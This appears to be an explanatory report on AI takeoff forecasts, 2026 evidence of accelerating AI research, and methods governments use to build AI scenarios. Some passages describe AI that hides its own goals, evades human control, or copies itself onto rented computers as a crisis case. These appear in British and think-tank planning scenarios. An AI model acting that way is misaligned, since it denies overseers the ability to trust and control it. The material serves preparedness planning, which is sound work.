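Software efficiency is how much ability developers get from a given amount of computation. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of human tasks, including designing chips and writing better training software. This raises both software efficiency and computation per dollar, so effective compute grows further for the next systems. AI also makes the economy grow, which gives investors more money to spend on training.

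Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20 percent of human work, weighted by its economic value, and AI that could do all of it. His central estimate was about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. The most important assumption is how much more effective compute the second system needs than the first. If it needs 10,000 times as much and effective compute grows tenfold a year, takeoff lasts four years, or less if AI helps speed up that growth. Other plausible assumptions give a takeoff of under a year to about a decade.

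A separate question is whether progress would keep accelerating if computing power stopped growing. A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to software efficiency. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, the results are as follows.

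| Value of *r* | Time for each further doubling | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long as the one before | About 1,000 years |
| 1 | The same as the one before | 10 years |
| 2 | About 30 percent less than the one before | A little over 3 years |

Good's intelligence explosion can happen only if *r* is above 1. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI researchers' ability to find them. Nobody knows the true value of *r*, and it could fall as software approaches its limits.

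The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 story, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025 and updated it during 2026. The model combines coding labour and computing power to work out how many experiments a company can run. It then multiplies this by "research taste", the skill of choosing the most informative experiments. The resulting progress raises software efficiency. The model multiplies software efficiency by the computation used in training to get effective compute. AI contributes mainly by writing code at first, and later by choosing experiments better than people do. The speed of takeoff depends most on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

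The group's own range for the date is wide. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, expect AI companies to succeed in building smarter-than-human systems "within the next 1 to 10 years". Kwa (2026), in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reached the title's forecast with a version of the AI Futures Model reduced to eight parameters. Neither forecast covers how fast AI will improve after it arrives.

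Evidence about the feedback loop itself began to appear in 2026, when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined internal data from the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving roughly twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

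Sarma and colleagues regard the extent to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities, but they expect competition to make companies reluctant to share this information. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors.

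Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws separate conclusions about the date and the feedback loop. AI is already speeding up research more than Davidson expected, which is strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come early. It is only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, which depends on three links:

- Better AI must supply much more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before.
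- The extra labour must produce more research even though experiments also need computing power. Anthropic's progress doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before, so labour clearly helps. But a shortage of computing power could still cap the acceleration at several times today's pace.
- More research must lead to better AI. Davidson thinks this link is a little stronger than before, because some of the acceleration seems to have come from progress becoming easier.

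Davidson concludes that the evidence does not yet settle whether there would be an explosion. Even without one, progress would be much faster once AI did all the research.

### Did progress break its trend in 2026?

The most striking sign of a break comes from pretraining, the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure this ability by the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that comes next. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because each reduction in loss usually takes a much larger increase in computing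 power than the one before.

The figure does not show why loss began to fall faster. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation than AI improving itself. For two years OpenAI had trouble training larger models, while its researchers kept finding improvements that it could not fully use. It solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of research at once, and then caught up on computing power. If gw is right, the fast decline will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas AI improving itself would keep the decline going.

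Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into more useful AI. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing them well. Much of their skill at science and programming comes from that stage. Broader measures of capability have not broken their trend the way loss has. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation for this gap, which is that models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers.

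One of those broader measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from scores on many tests. It shows an earlier acceleration in 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts, nostalgebraist argues that the shift to reasoning models may also explain Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024 and then held steady, while Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI agents were driving a feedback loop, one might expect the leading companies to speed up repeatedly, but each seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic's increase perhaps came later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

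The same data can also support either a higher rate of progress or a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that it fits a substantial jump when the larger Mythos model arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Because the chart has so few models, the choice between one steeper line and a jump followed by a less steep line depends heavily on which models the analyst includes.

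### Mathematics and paid remote work

Progress in mathematics looks much more like a break. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a whole year was four. An Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, in November 2026.

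The new results are not mainly lucky finds. A single counterexample can disprove a general claim, so a machine might produce many of them by trying huge numbers of cases. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share in OpenAI's October release, 78 of 372 results. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model got a full or partial result on roughly 9 percent of them. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

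The number of solved problems can jump even when the underlying ability rises smoothly. If hundreds of problems are similarly difficult, a small improvement may bring many of them within reach at once. Attempts are also cheap enough that a company can try thousands of problems in the same week, which makes the jump sharper. The jump still matters to planners, because anything that depends on those problems staying unsolved changes just as quickly.

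Mathematics also suits the way companies train AI. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, and a computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests without waiting for a person, so a model can practise millions of times. In business strategy or school reform, good results may take years to appear and people may disagree about what counts as good. AI could therefore improve suddenly at tasks that computers can check and slowly at others. Even in programming, code can pass the tests and still not be good enough to use. METR reported in March 2026, in one of its *Notes*, that human maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a well-known set of automatic tests.

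Epoch AI similarly found that progress on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because companies had not been training their models for such restricted conditions.

AI has also progressed rapidly on work judged by people rather than by a proof checker. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as design and data analysis. They counted how often the finished work was judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

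However, the index has a pass mark, so part of the rise may come from projects that narrowly failed in 2025. Anthropic's table also gives two other leading models scores of about 21 percent, so a single company's best system accounts for about half of the latest score. Freelance projects also come with written instructions and a finished product that a judge can inspect, while much paid work, such as managing a team or earning a client's trust, has neither. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the results in OpenAI's October release, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

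The 2026 evidence fits more than one reading, but new data could help to tell them apart.

| Reading | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI research is feeding on itself | Progress keeps accelerating at several companies while their computing power grows at a steady rate | Progress settles at a new, constant rate |
| Companies have made one-off gains | Each company speeds up once after adopting a known method or fixing a known problem | Companies speed up again without a new method or a surge in computing power |
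| AI is jumping ahead only where computers can check the work | Scores on proofs and programming tests keep pulling away from scores on work that people judge | Long, loosely defined projects improve just as quickly |

Evidence that AI's general ability is improving quickly is currently much stronger than evidence that it will jump suddenly. Scenarios written now should therefore give a lot of room to a path on which AI improves very quickly but governments can see it happening and have perhaps a year or two to act. They should also include a path with a sudden jump, because earlier technologies have jumped and companies keep their strongest systems private for a time. This privacy means a company could cross an important threshold months before anyone outside knew, even if its own researchers had seen steady progress.

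## Choosing which uncertainties to vary

Scenarios can differ in more than the speed of AI progress. Governments may cooperate or compete, and employers may use AI to help their staff or to replace them. Each extra yes-or-no factor doubles the number of possible combinations, so planners have to choose a few factors to vary, and the right ones depend on what the scenarios are for.

### The decision and the end year

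*The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024), the British government's guide to scenario methods, tells planners to agree on a "scoping question" before anything else. A transport ministry, for example, could ask about the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. If it asks only about the car, it will probably miss wider changes in how people travel.

The question also needs an end year, which affects what counts as uncertain. A ministry planning to 2030 can reasonably assume that robots will not have replaced most care workers, but this becomes uncertain if it plans to 2040. The toolkit recommends looking at least five years ahead, and usually 10 to 20. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, looks only about four years ahead, with a few paragraphs on how each scenario might continue to 2040. A short horizon makes sense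 for a technology that changes this quickly, but it is too short for some decisions, such as whether to approve a power station that may not open until after 2030.

Britain's health department adapted these scenarios and changed the factors to fit its own decisions. It took high AI capability as given because it wanted to know how the health service would use and govern advanced AI. It also narrowed global cooperation to whether Britain would build or buy its AI and how much say it would have over international standards. These changes made the exercise more relevant, but the department then tested its plans only against the three scenarios with advanced AI. If a hospital trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans, the department would not learn from those tests what happens if AI progress stalls.

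### Sorting the candidates

Planners next list everything that might affect the answer. The toolkit suggests a workshop in which participants consider political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental changes in turn. They describe each change specifically, writing "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". They then judge how important each factor is to the question and how certain its outcome is.

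The scenarios should vary the factors that are both important and uncertain, which are called critical uncertainties. If a factor is important but its outcome is fairly certain, the government should act on it now. Planners monitor uncertain factors that do not yet seem important, and set aside factors that are neither important nor uncertain.

The Government Office for Science's *Net zero society* (2024) describes how this worked for climate policy. Thirty-five people from government, business and academia scored each factor from −4 to +4 for importance and again for uncertainty. Renewable electricity was important for cutting emissions, but trends and existing policies already made its path fairly clear, so it was not a critical uncertainty. Wack's planners at Shell had similarly treated an oil squeeze as nearly certain and varied the world's response to it.

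With AI, it is harder to agree on what is certain. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, but it made industry concentration one of its critical uncertainties. That was sensible, because a more open market would greatly affect a country that buys most of its AI from abroad.

### Six scales for 2030

The office chose six critical uncertainties and gave each a scale from 1 to 5.

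| Uncertainty | A score of 1 | A score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows, and AI struggles with long, open-ended tasks | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
| Security | AI often evades human control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and less severe |
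| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with tight limits on its autonomy | People use AI throughout the economy and daily life, and give it wide autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mainly helps workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to conflict and disrupts supply chains | Rivalry continues, but countries agree on shared standards |

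Each scale runs between plausible extremes for 2030, not the lowest and highest values imaginable. For example, AI is in widespread use even at 1 on adoption, and some criminals misuse it even at 5 on security.

An extreme that seems plausible can become outdated very quickly. At level 1, the lowest for capability, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs on its own. Within six months of publication, AI had solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. In mathematics at least, AI had already passed the lowest level the office thought plausible for 2030.

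Each scale also combines several narrower questions, 28 in all, which causes problems when the answers can move in different directions. The Government Office for Science's earlier set, described in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, used a single uncertainty to cover both how much people would use AI and how that use would affect their jobs. But a hospital could give every doctor an AI note-taker without dismissing anyone, while a bank could replace its call centres with AI and use it for little else. After reviewers commented on that set, the office separated labour displacement from adoption.

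Planners can spot this mistake when two very different futures get the same score. The security scale still has the problem because it covers both whether AI does what its operators intend and whether criminals can misuse it. An AI system that obeyed every instruction would do well on the first and badly on the second. In the office's most extreme scenario, the leading AI systems resist attempts to bypass their safeguards but secretly pursue their own goals. That scenario's security score is 1, but a minister could not tell from the score alone whether to spend more on fighting cybercrime or on research into controlling AI.

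### Cutting 25 factors to nine

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, treated misuse and control as separate factors in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). It began with 25 factors that it thought could change a major decision, such as where to invest billions or what an international agreement should cover. It then cut the list to nine by looking for causal independence, meaning that each remaining factor had to add something the others did not.

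The Centre called some of the rejected factors upstream and others downstream. An upstream factor matters mainly because it influences one or more of the nine it kept. A global recession, for example, would make it harder for AI companies to raise money, so AI would be less likely to automate AI research this decade. A writer can use the recession to explain slow progress without creating separate scenarios for it. A downstream factor is largely a result of the others. The Centre classed job losses as downstream because they depend heavily on how well AI can work without supervision.

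The published tables list 22 of the 25 factors, including all nine that the Centre kept.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| Core (all nine) | Economically useful AI agents; automated AI research; guardrails against misuse; alignment methods that still work on AI more capable than people; a narrow American lead over China; one developer clearly in front; powerful models that anyone can download; an escalating race between the United States and China; a multilateral safety agreement |
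| Upstream (examples) | Public backlash; global recession; a shortage of training data; a Chinese move against Taiwan that cuts off AI chips; a sudden takeoff |
| Downstream (all three listed) | More than a billion people using AI every week; a rise in unemployment; AI that can undermine nuclear deterrence |

The British set varies job losses separately, while the Centre treats them as a consequence of other changes. Either approach can be right, depending on who will use the scenarios. A finance ministry needs to know how many people will lose their jobs and stop paying income tax. An official negotiating a treaty on AI safety can usually let job losses follow from the rest of the scenario.

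The Centre also used yes-or-no questions instead of scales. The answer for automated AI research is yes if AI agents can "speed up the entire AI R&D process by at least a factor 3x", whether or not a company uses them that way. A developer is clearly in front if it is "at least 1 year ahead of its competitors". These definitions make it harder for two people to use the same label for different things. But yes-or-no answers also lose information, because a threefold speed-up and a thirtyfold one both count as a yes.

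Precise thresholds can also go out of date. The Centre counts a downloadable model as powerful if its training used more than 10^27 calculations. It estimated that the largest training run of 2024 used nearly half that many and expected the figure to more than double the following year, so a model just over the threshold may soon be unremarkable. The threshold of a billion weekly users had a similar problem, since ChatGPT alone had about 800 million by October 2025. A lead of at least a year should remain meaningful for longer because it compares developers with one another.

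The nine factors are also not fully independent. If an American company is a year ahead of every competitor, America's lead over China cannot be less than a year. Planners can remove such contradictions later, when they combine the factors into scenarios.

Putting sudden takeoff upstream is more questionable. The Centre defines it as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month, and says its main effect is to raise the chance of misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. But a sudden takeoff would also leave less time to respond, and Sarma and colleagues cite policy exercises from 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how much time they thought they had. A government could have a month to respond in one scenario and two years in another, even if both scenarios had the same answers on all nine factors.

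The Centre did later arrange its finished scenarios partly by the speed of AI progress. The British capability scale has a similar gap, because it measures how capable AI is in 2030, not how suddenly it reached that level. If a decision depends on warning time, planners should vary warning time directly.

### What AI can do and what people do with it

Capability and use need separate treatment because either can change without the other. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages:

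- **Capability existence:** a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
- **Operational deployment:** widely used products or ways of working include that ability, but society has not yet changed much.
- **Societal transformation onset:** AI begins to have large, measurable effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries.

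An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the researcher is usually forecasting when AI will gain certain capabilities and the economist when it will transform the economy.

The gaps between the stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. AI may spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and very capable AI might itself help organisations adopt it. But a company could keep a powerful system to itself for legal or strategic reasons, so even the first gap might last some time.

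Britain already has a gap between what AI can do and how much firms use it. According to the Government Office for Science, about one firm in four used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. The office's scales for capability, adoption and labour displacement roughly match the three stages. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* is narrower, with four scenarios for AI progress that others can use as a baseline for studying AI's effects.

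Scenarios may still link factors that are rated on separate scales. The British office generally assumed that more capable AI would be adopted more widely, because reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. None of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption, though the office admits that this could happen if access were heavily restricted or if laws, organisations and public attitudes hindered adoption.

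The omission matters because such a future is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, at least for the first decades. For example, AI in 2030 might be able to do most legal work, but courts might refuse documents that no human lawyer has checked. A government that expected mass unemployment among lawyers would have prepared for the wrong problem, while criminals could still use the same AI for fraud. Planners can catch this kind of omission by comparing the scores for all their scenarios. If two scores always rise and fall together, the planners have treated two uncertainties as one.

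### Leaving out the government's own policy

The British scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can use them to test policies. Suppose a scenario included a successful retraining programme that had kept unemployment low. A minister who tested a new retraining programme against that scenario would find few unemployed people to help, and might wrongly conclude that retraining was unnecessary.

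This rule covers only the British government, so other governments still act in the scenarios. In some, for instance, the United States restricts access to its best AI. An American official would need a different set of scenarios, because that restriction is one of the choices the official might want to test. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios are not policy-free in this way, since one of their nine factors is a binding agreement that includes the European Union. A European official could use a scenario with the agreement to plan for its effects, but not to decide whether to sign it.

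Leaving out the government's own policy makes the scenarios less realistic. In the most extreme British scenario, unemployment rises above recession levels and a deceptive AI system controls critical infrastructure, yet the government takes no new action. A real government would respond, and voters would insist on it. The scenario is better read as a description of the situation a policy would have to deal with than as a forecast.

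The rule can also exclude an important cause. The Government Office for Science says that public trust could be one of the biggest influences on adoption, especially if distrust led the government to step in. But the scenarios cannot include that chain of events, because government intervention is outside their scope.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that the British set explores possible worlds instead of focusing on what the government must be able to do. They would start with a specific emergency, such as an unreleased AI model copying itself onto rented computers. Officials would then ask who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers that agency would need to shut the model down. They accept that exploring possible worlds may be a necessary first step.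 Policy-free scenarios can supply the emergencies, but someone still has to work out how to respond to them.

### Factors that stay the same in every scenario

A factor that planners decide not to vary still takes some value in every scenario, and the writer may choose that value without noticing. The British office acknowledges that its six uncertainties do not focus on social effects such as loneliness, inequality and the quality of jobs. Some appear in its scenarios anyway. Many young people come to depend on AI companions both in the scenario with the slowest progress and lowest adoption and in the one with the fastest progress. That may be a fair guess, but an education ministry cannot compare those two futures with one in which AI companions do little harm.

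Unexamined choices about which factors to vary can distort preparation. Mengesha and colleagues describe 15 national planning scenarios that American officials used to decide what emergency services should be able to do. Twelve involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist threats. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the factors in advance and finding a scenario for every combination. In their own work, they used three yes-or-no factors, including whether anyone intended the harm, which gave eight scenarios for each type of threat. They say this makes bias easier to see, but don't claim that it eliminates bias.

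Planners can also write down what they assume about each factor they leave fixed. The British office does some of this in an annex, where it says that its scenarios with more adoption and job losses assume Britain keeps its access to foreign AI models. Losing that access would matter enormously to a hospital or bank that relies on an American model, and nobody can be sure it won't happen. A department responsible for such organisations should therefore vary access to foreign models in its scenarios.

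## Reducing many combinations to a few scenarios

Six factors with two possible outcomes each make 64 possible futures, too many for a minister to read about. Planners mostly use one of three methods to reduce them to a handful. They combine the outcomes of two factors and leave out the rest, remove combinations whose outcomes contradict each other, or work out which combinations would last once the factors begin to influence one another.

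### Crossing two factors

To make a two-by-two matrix, planners choose the two factors they consider most important and uncertain and pick two contrasting outcomes for each. They draw a square with four boxes, one for each combination of outcomes, and write a scenario for each box. For example, a planner could cross the speed of AI progress with the number of companies that control the best systems. One box would describe fast progress led by one or two companies, and the opposite box would describe slow progress shared among many. A group can do this in a single workshop, and people who were not there can understand the result quickly.

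Someone still has to choose which combinations to develop into scenarios. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) illustrates this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, in which the two factors are whether the oil producers act together and whether the Middle East stays at peace. The paper develops two of the four combinations. In one, war breaks out and united producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers are divided, peace holds and the economy keeps growing. The paper leaves out the remaining two because an analyst would find them less insightful, but one of them, united producers in a peaceful region, matched Shell's own "surprise-free" scenario at the time.

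The method also hides whatever the two factors leave out. The AI square above doesn't cover whether AI systems do what their developers intend. The writer has to decide that separately for each box, and may link fast progress with loss of control without noticing. A square works best when two factors dominate the decision and neither depends much on the other. If fast progress tends to put one company far ahead, the box where many companies share fast progress will be hard to fill.

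### Checking outcomes in pairs

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to look for new kinds of jet engine, and Tom Ritchey later adapted it to policy problems that are hard to put into numbers. It has four steps:

1. List the factors and the possible outcomes of each.
2. Form every combination that takes one outcome from each factor.
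3. Compare the outcomes two at a time and mark the pairs that could not occur together.
4. Remove every combination that contains a marked pair.

Checking pairs of levels saves a great deal of effort when there are many factors. The six British scales for 2030 have five levels each, which makes 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs. If officials decide that the lowest level of capability cannot occur with the highest level of job losses, they rule out 625 combinations at once.

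Planners can rate consistency on a scale rather than as yes or no. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of the signs of technology Earth might show in the future, rated each pair from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. A language model supplied arguments about the pairs, and the researchers made the final assessment.

People rating pairs of outcomes can easily confuse pairs that contradict each other with pairs that are merely unlikely. AI that hardly anyone uses cannot also have put millions of people out of work, but very capable AI that few firms use is possible, even if unexpected. If planners reject pairs because they seem unlikely, they will end up with the futures they already had in mind.

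Checking outcomes in pairs can also miss a conflict among three of them, so planners sometimes check groups of three as well. For example, a government can combine any two of higher spending, lower taxes and no extra borrowing, but usually not all three. Morphological analysis suits problems with perhaps five to ten factors, where experts can say which outcomes are compatible. It does not show whether one outcome would make another more likely.

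### Adding up the influences

*Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes a method that accounts for how the outcomes of different factors influence one another. Experts judge how strongly each outcome encourages or discourages every outcome of the other factors, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. To test a combination, planners add up the influence of its outcomes on each possible outcome of every factor. The combination is consistent if the outcome it includes for each factor has the highest total for that factor, or ties for it.

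In a small invented example, experts agree on three factors: whether AI progress is fast or slow, whether use is wide or narrow, and whether serious incidents are frequent or rare.

| Outcome | Effect on fast progress | Effect on wide use | Effect on frequent incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +1 |
| Wide use | +2 | – | +2 |
| Frequent incidents | −1 | −1 | – |

Opposite outcomes have effects of equal size and opposite sign, so rare incidents add 1 to fast progress and 1 to wide use. A positive total favours the outcome at the top of the column, and a negative total its opposite.

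Many people would like a future with fast progress, wide use and rare incidents, but that combination is inconsistent. Fast progress and wide use each have a total of +3, so both would continue, but together they also give frequent incidents a total of +3, so incidents would not stay rare. If incidents become frequent, the totals for fast progress and wide use fall to +1 each, which is still enough to sustain them, so that combination is consistent. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other consistent one is slow progress, narrow use and rare incidents.

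In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people each agree with a statement, disagree with it or don't care. Only two of the 243 possible combinations of opinions are consistent with the influence each person has on the others. In both, two of the people, Tom and Ray, share an opinion although neither influences the other directly. Someone who checked only the relationship between Tom and Ray would have no reason to expect this.

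The results can depend heavily on a single number. If the experts in the AI example decide that frequent incidents reduce use by 3 rather than 1, no combination is consistent. Frequent incidents make people cut back on AI, so progress slows and incidents become rare. People then return to AI, progress speeds up, and incidents become frequent again. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which applies the method to the years 2025 to 2050, confirms that repeated updating can end in either a cycle like this or a stable scenario.

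Cross-impact balances suit problems in which the factors strongly affect one another and experts have time to judge each effect. The six British scales would require 750 separate scores, some of them hard to supply. For example, the Government Office for Science thinks that very capable AI could either set off an arms race or prompt countries to cooperate, and an expert would have to express both possibilities in one score. Consistent combinations also tend to persist, but planners sometimes need to consider ones that don't. During a fast takeoff, nothing may stay the same for long, and the most dangerous moment could be a combination excluded as unstable.

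### From 32 combinations to five British scenarios

For its first set of AI scenarios, in 2023, the Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis. It gave each of five factors two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The office tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations it found implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

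In *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the Government Office for Science tested combinations of extremes for consistency, but its finished scenarios also used values between them. It scored each scenario's factors from 1 to 5, and "AI 'Wild West'" had an extreme score on only one, access to AI. The consistency tests narrowed the choice, but people still had to decide where each scenario belonged between the extremes.

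The Government Office for Science rewrote all five scenarios for 2026 but kept many of the themes. Three of the new scenarios have clear predecessors, and a fourth merges two earlier ones. The fifth, Augmented Growth, is new. The office had deliberately left out largely benign futures in 2023, and it added this one to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

The 2026 scenarios have three levels of capability. If progress slows, AI in 2030 outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. If progress takes off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A high score on the six scales is good for security but means more labour displacement.

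| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good training data are scarce. A market correction reduces growth, firms give AI little autonomy, and job losses mainly affect junior staff. AI is equally capable in the Open Frontier scenario, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come close to the best private ones. Small firms adapt them cheaply. Criminals and hostile states also use them for hacking campaigns that can run for weeks.

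AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks in both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work. Many new jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable during an economic boom. In Transformation Economy, firms replace staff quickly, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Two American companies dominate the market, and most of the profits leave Britain.

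In Take-Off, AI automates AI research and outperforms experts from 2029. The American government and the leading companies jointly control the best systems, and Britain gets access months later. The leading system hides goals of its own, but officials dismiss the warning signs because they fear falling behind China.

The most useful feature of this set is its two pairs of scenarios, each matched in AI capability. An employment minister can compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy and see that the same AI could lead to either a boom or mass unemployment, depending on who owns it and how firms use it. Take-Off is not paired with another scenario, so readers cannot compare a takeoff that goes badly with one that goes well.

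### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations started with nine yes-or-no factors, which can combine in 512 ways. It used four published rules to remove the combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. The factors fall into four groups that the rules treat separately.

| Factors | Combinations | What the rules remove | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
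| Automated AI research; a reliable alignment method; a US–China race | 8 | Where research is not automated, any combination with a race or without an alignment method | 5 |
| A clear front-runner; a narrow American lead over China; a safety agreement | 8 | A front-runner and a narrow lead without an agreement | 7 |
| Powerful open-weight models; guardrails against misuse | 4 | One of the four combinations | 3 |
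| Economically useful AI agents | 2 | Nothing | 2 |

In the first group, all four combinations with automated research remain, but only one without it. The total is therefore 5 × 7 × 3 × 2, or 210.

Because the Centre published its rules, readers can check them, and none follows from logic alone. The rule about the front-runner comes closest, since an American front-runner would have more than a narrow lead over China. But the rule also excludes a possible future in which a Chinese company is two years ahead. There would then be a clear front-runner, and America's lead would still be under a year because America would be behind.

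The Centre ruled out a race without automated research because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority until AI could greatly speed up its own development. In the Centre's own Arms race scenario, however, the American president starts a secret national project in 2026 because AI has become good at hacking, about a year before AI agents dramatically accelerate the research. So a government might start such a race and then find that research never speeds up.

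The Centre based the alignment rule on the reasoning that AI would be less capable and less autonomous if it did not automate AI research, so aligning it would matter less. Taken literally, the rule removes any future in which AI research is not automated and nobody knows how to align AI more capable than people. This seems to include the Centre's Plateau scenario, in which progress stalls and nobody announces a method for doing so.

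The rule on open-weight models has a more basic problem, which is that its wording and coding don't match. The Centre said it left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse, but the rule as coded removed futures with powerful open-weight models and inadequate guardrails, where misuse is most likely. The count is 210 either way because each version removes one combination of the two factors. The finished scenarios follow the wording more closely, since they include several waves of attacks by people using open-weight models.

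The Centre then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups. If changing a factor would not alter what a scenario meant for policy, it treated the change as a variation on the same story. For example, one group had automated research, a narrow American lead and no international treaty. Under the published rules, 24 of the 210 combinations fit that description. They differ in ways some officials would consider important, such as whether open-weight models are powerful and whether anyone has solved alignment.

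The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Outside experts who later commented on the drafts suggested that it could also lead to a long stand-off, so the Centre wrote both endings. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

Most of this reduction came from people's judgement. The Centre's rules and the British consistency tests, which were themselves largely judgements, each left 41 percent of the original combinations. The Centre then cut its remaining 210 to about ten by deciding which differences mattered, and the British experts cut their 13 to five by voting. The main benefit of starting from 512 combinations is that planners see combinations they would not have thought of and can record why they dropped them. It does not show that the final scenarios are the only ones that survive careful scrutiny.

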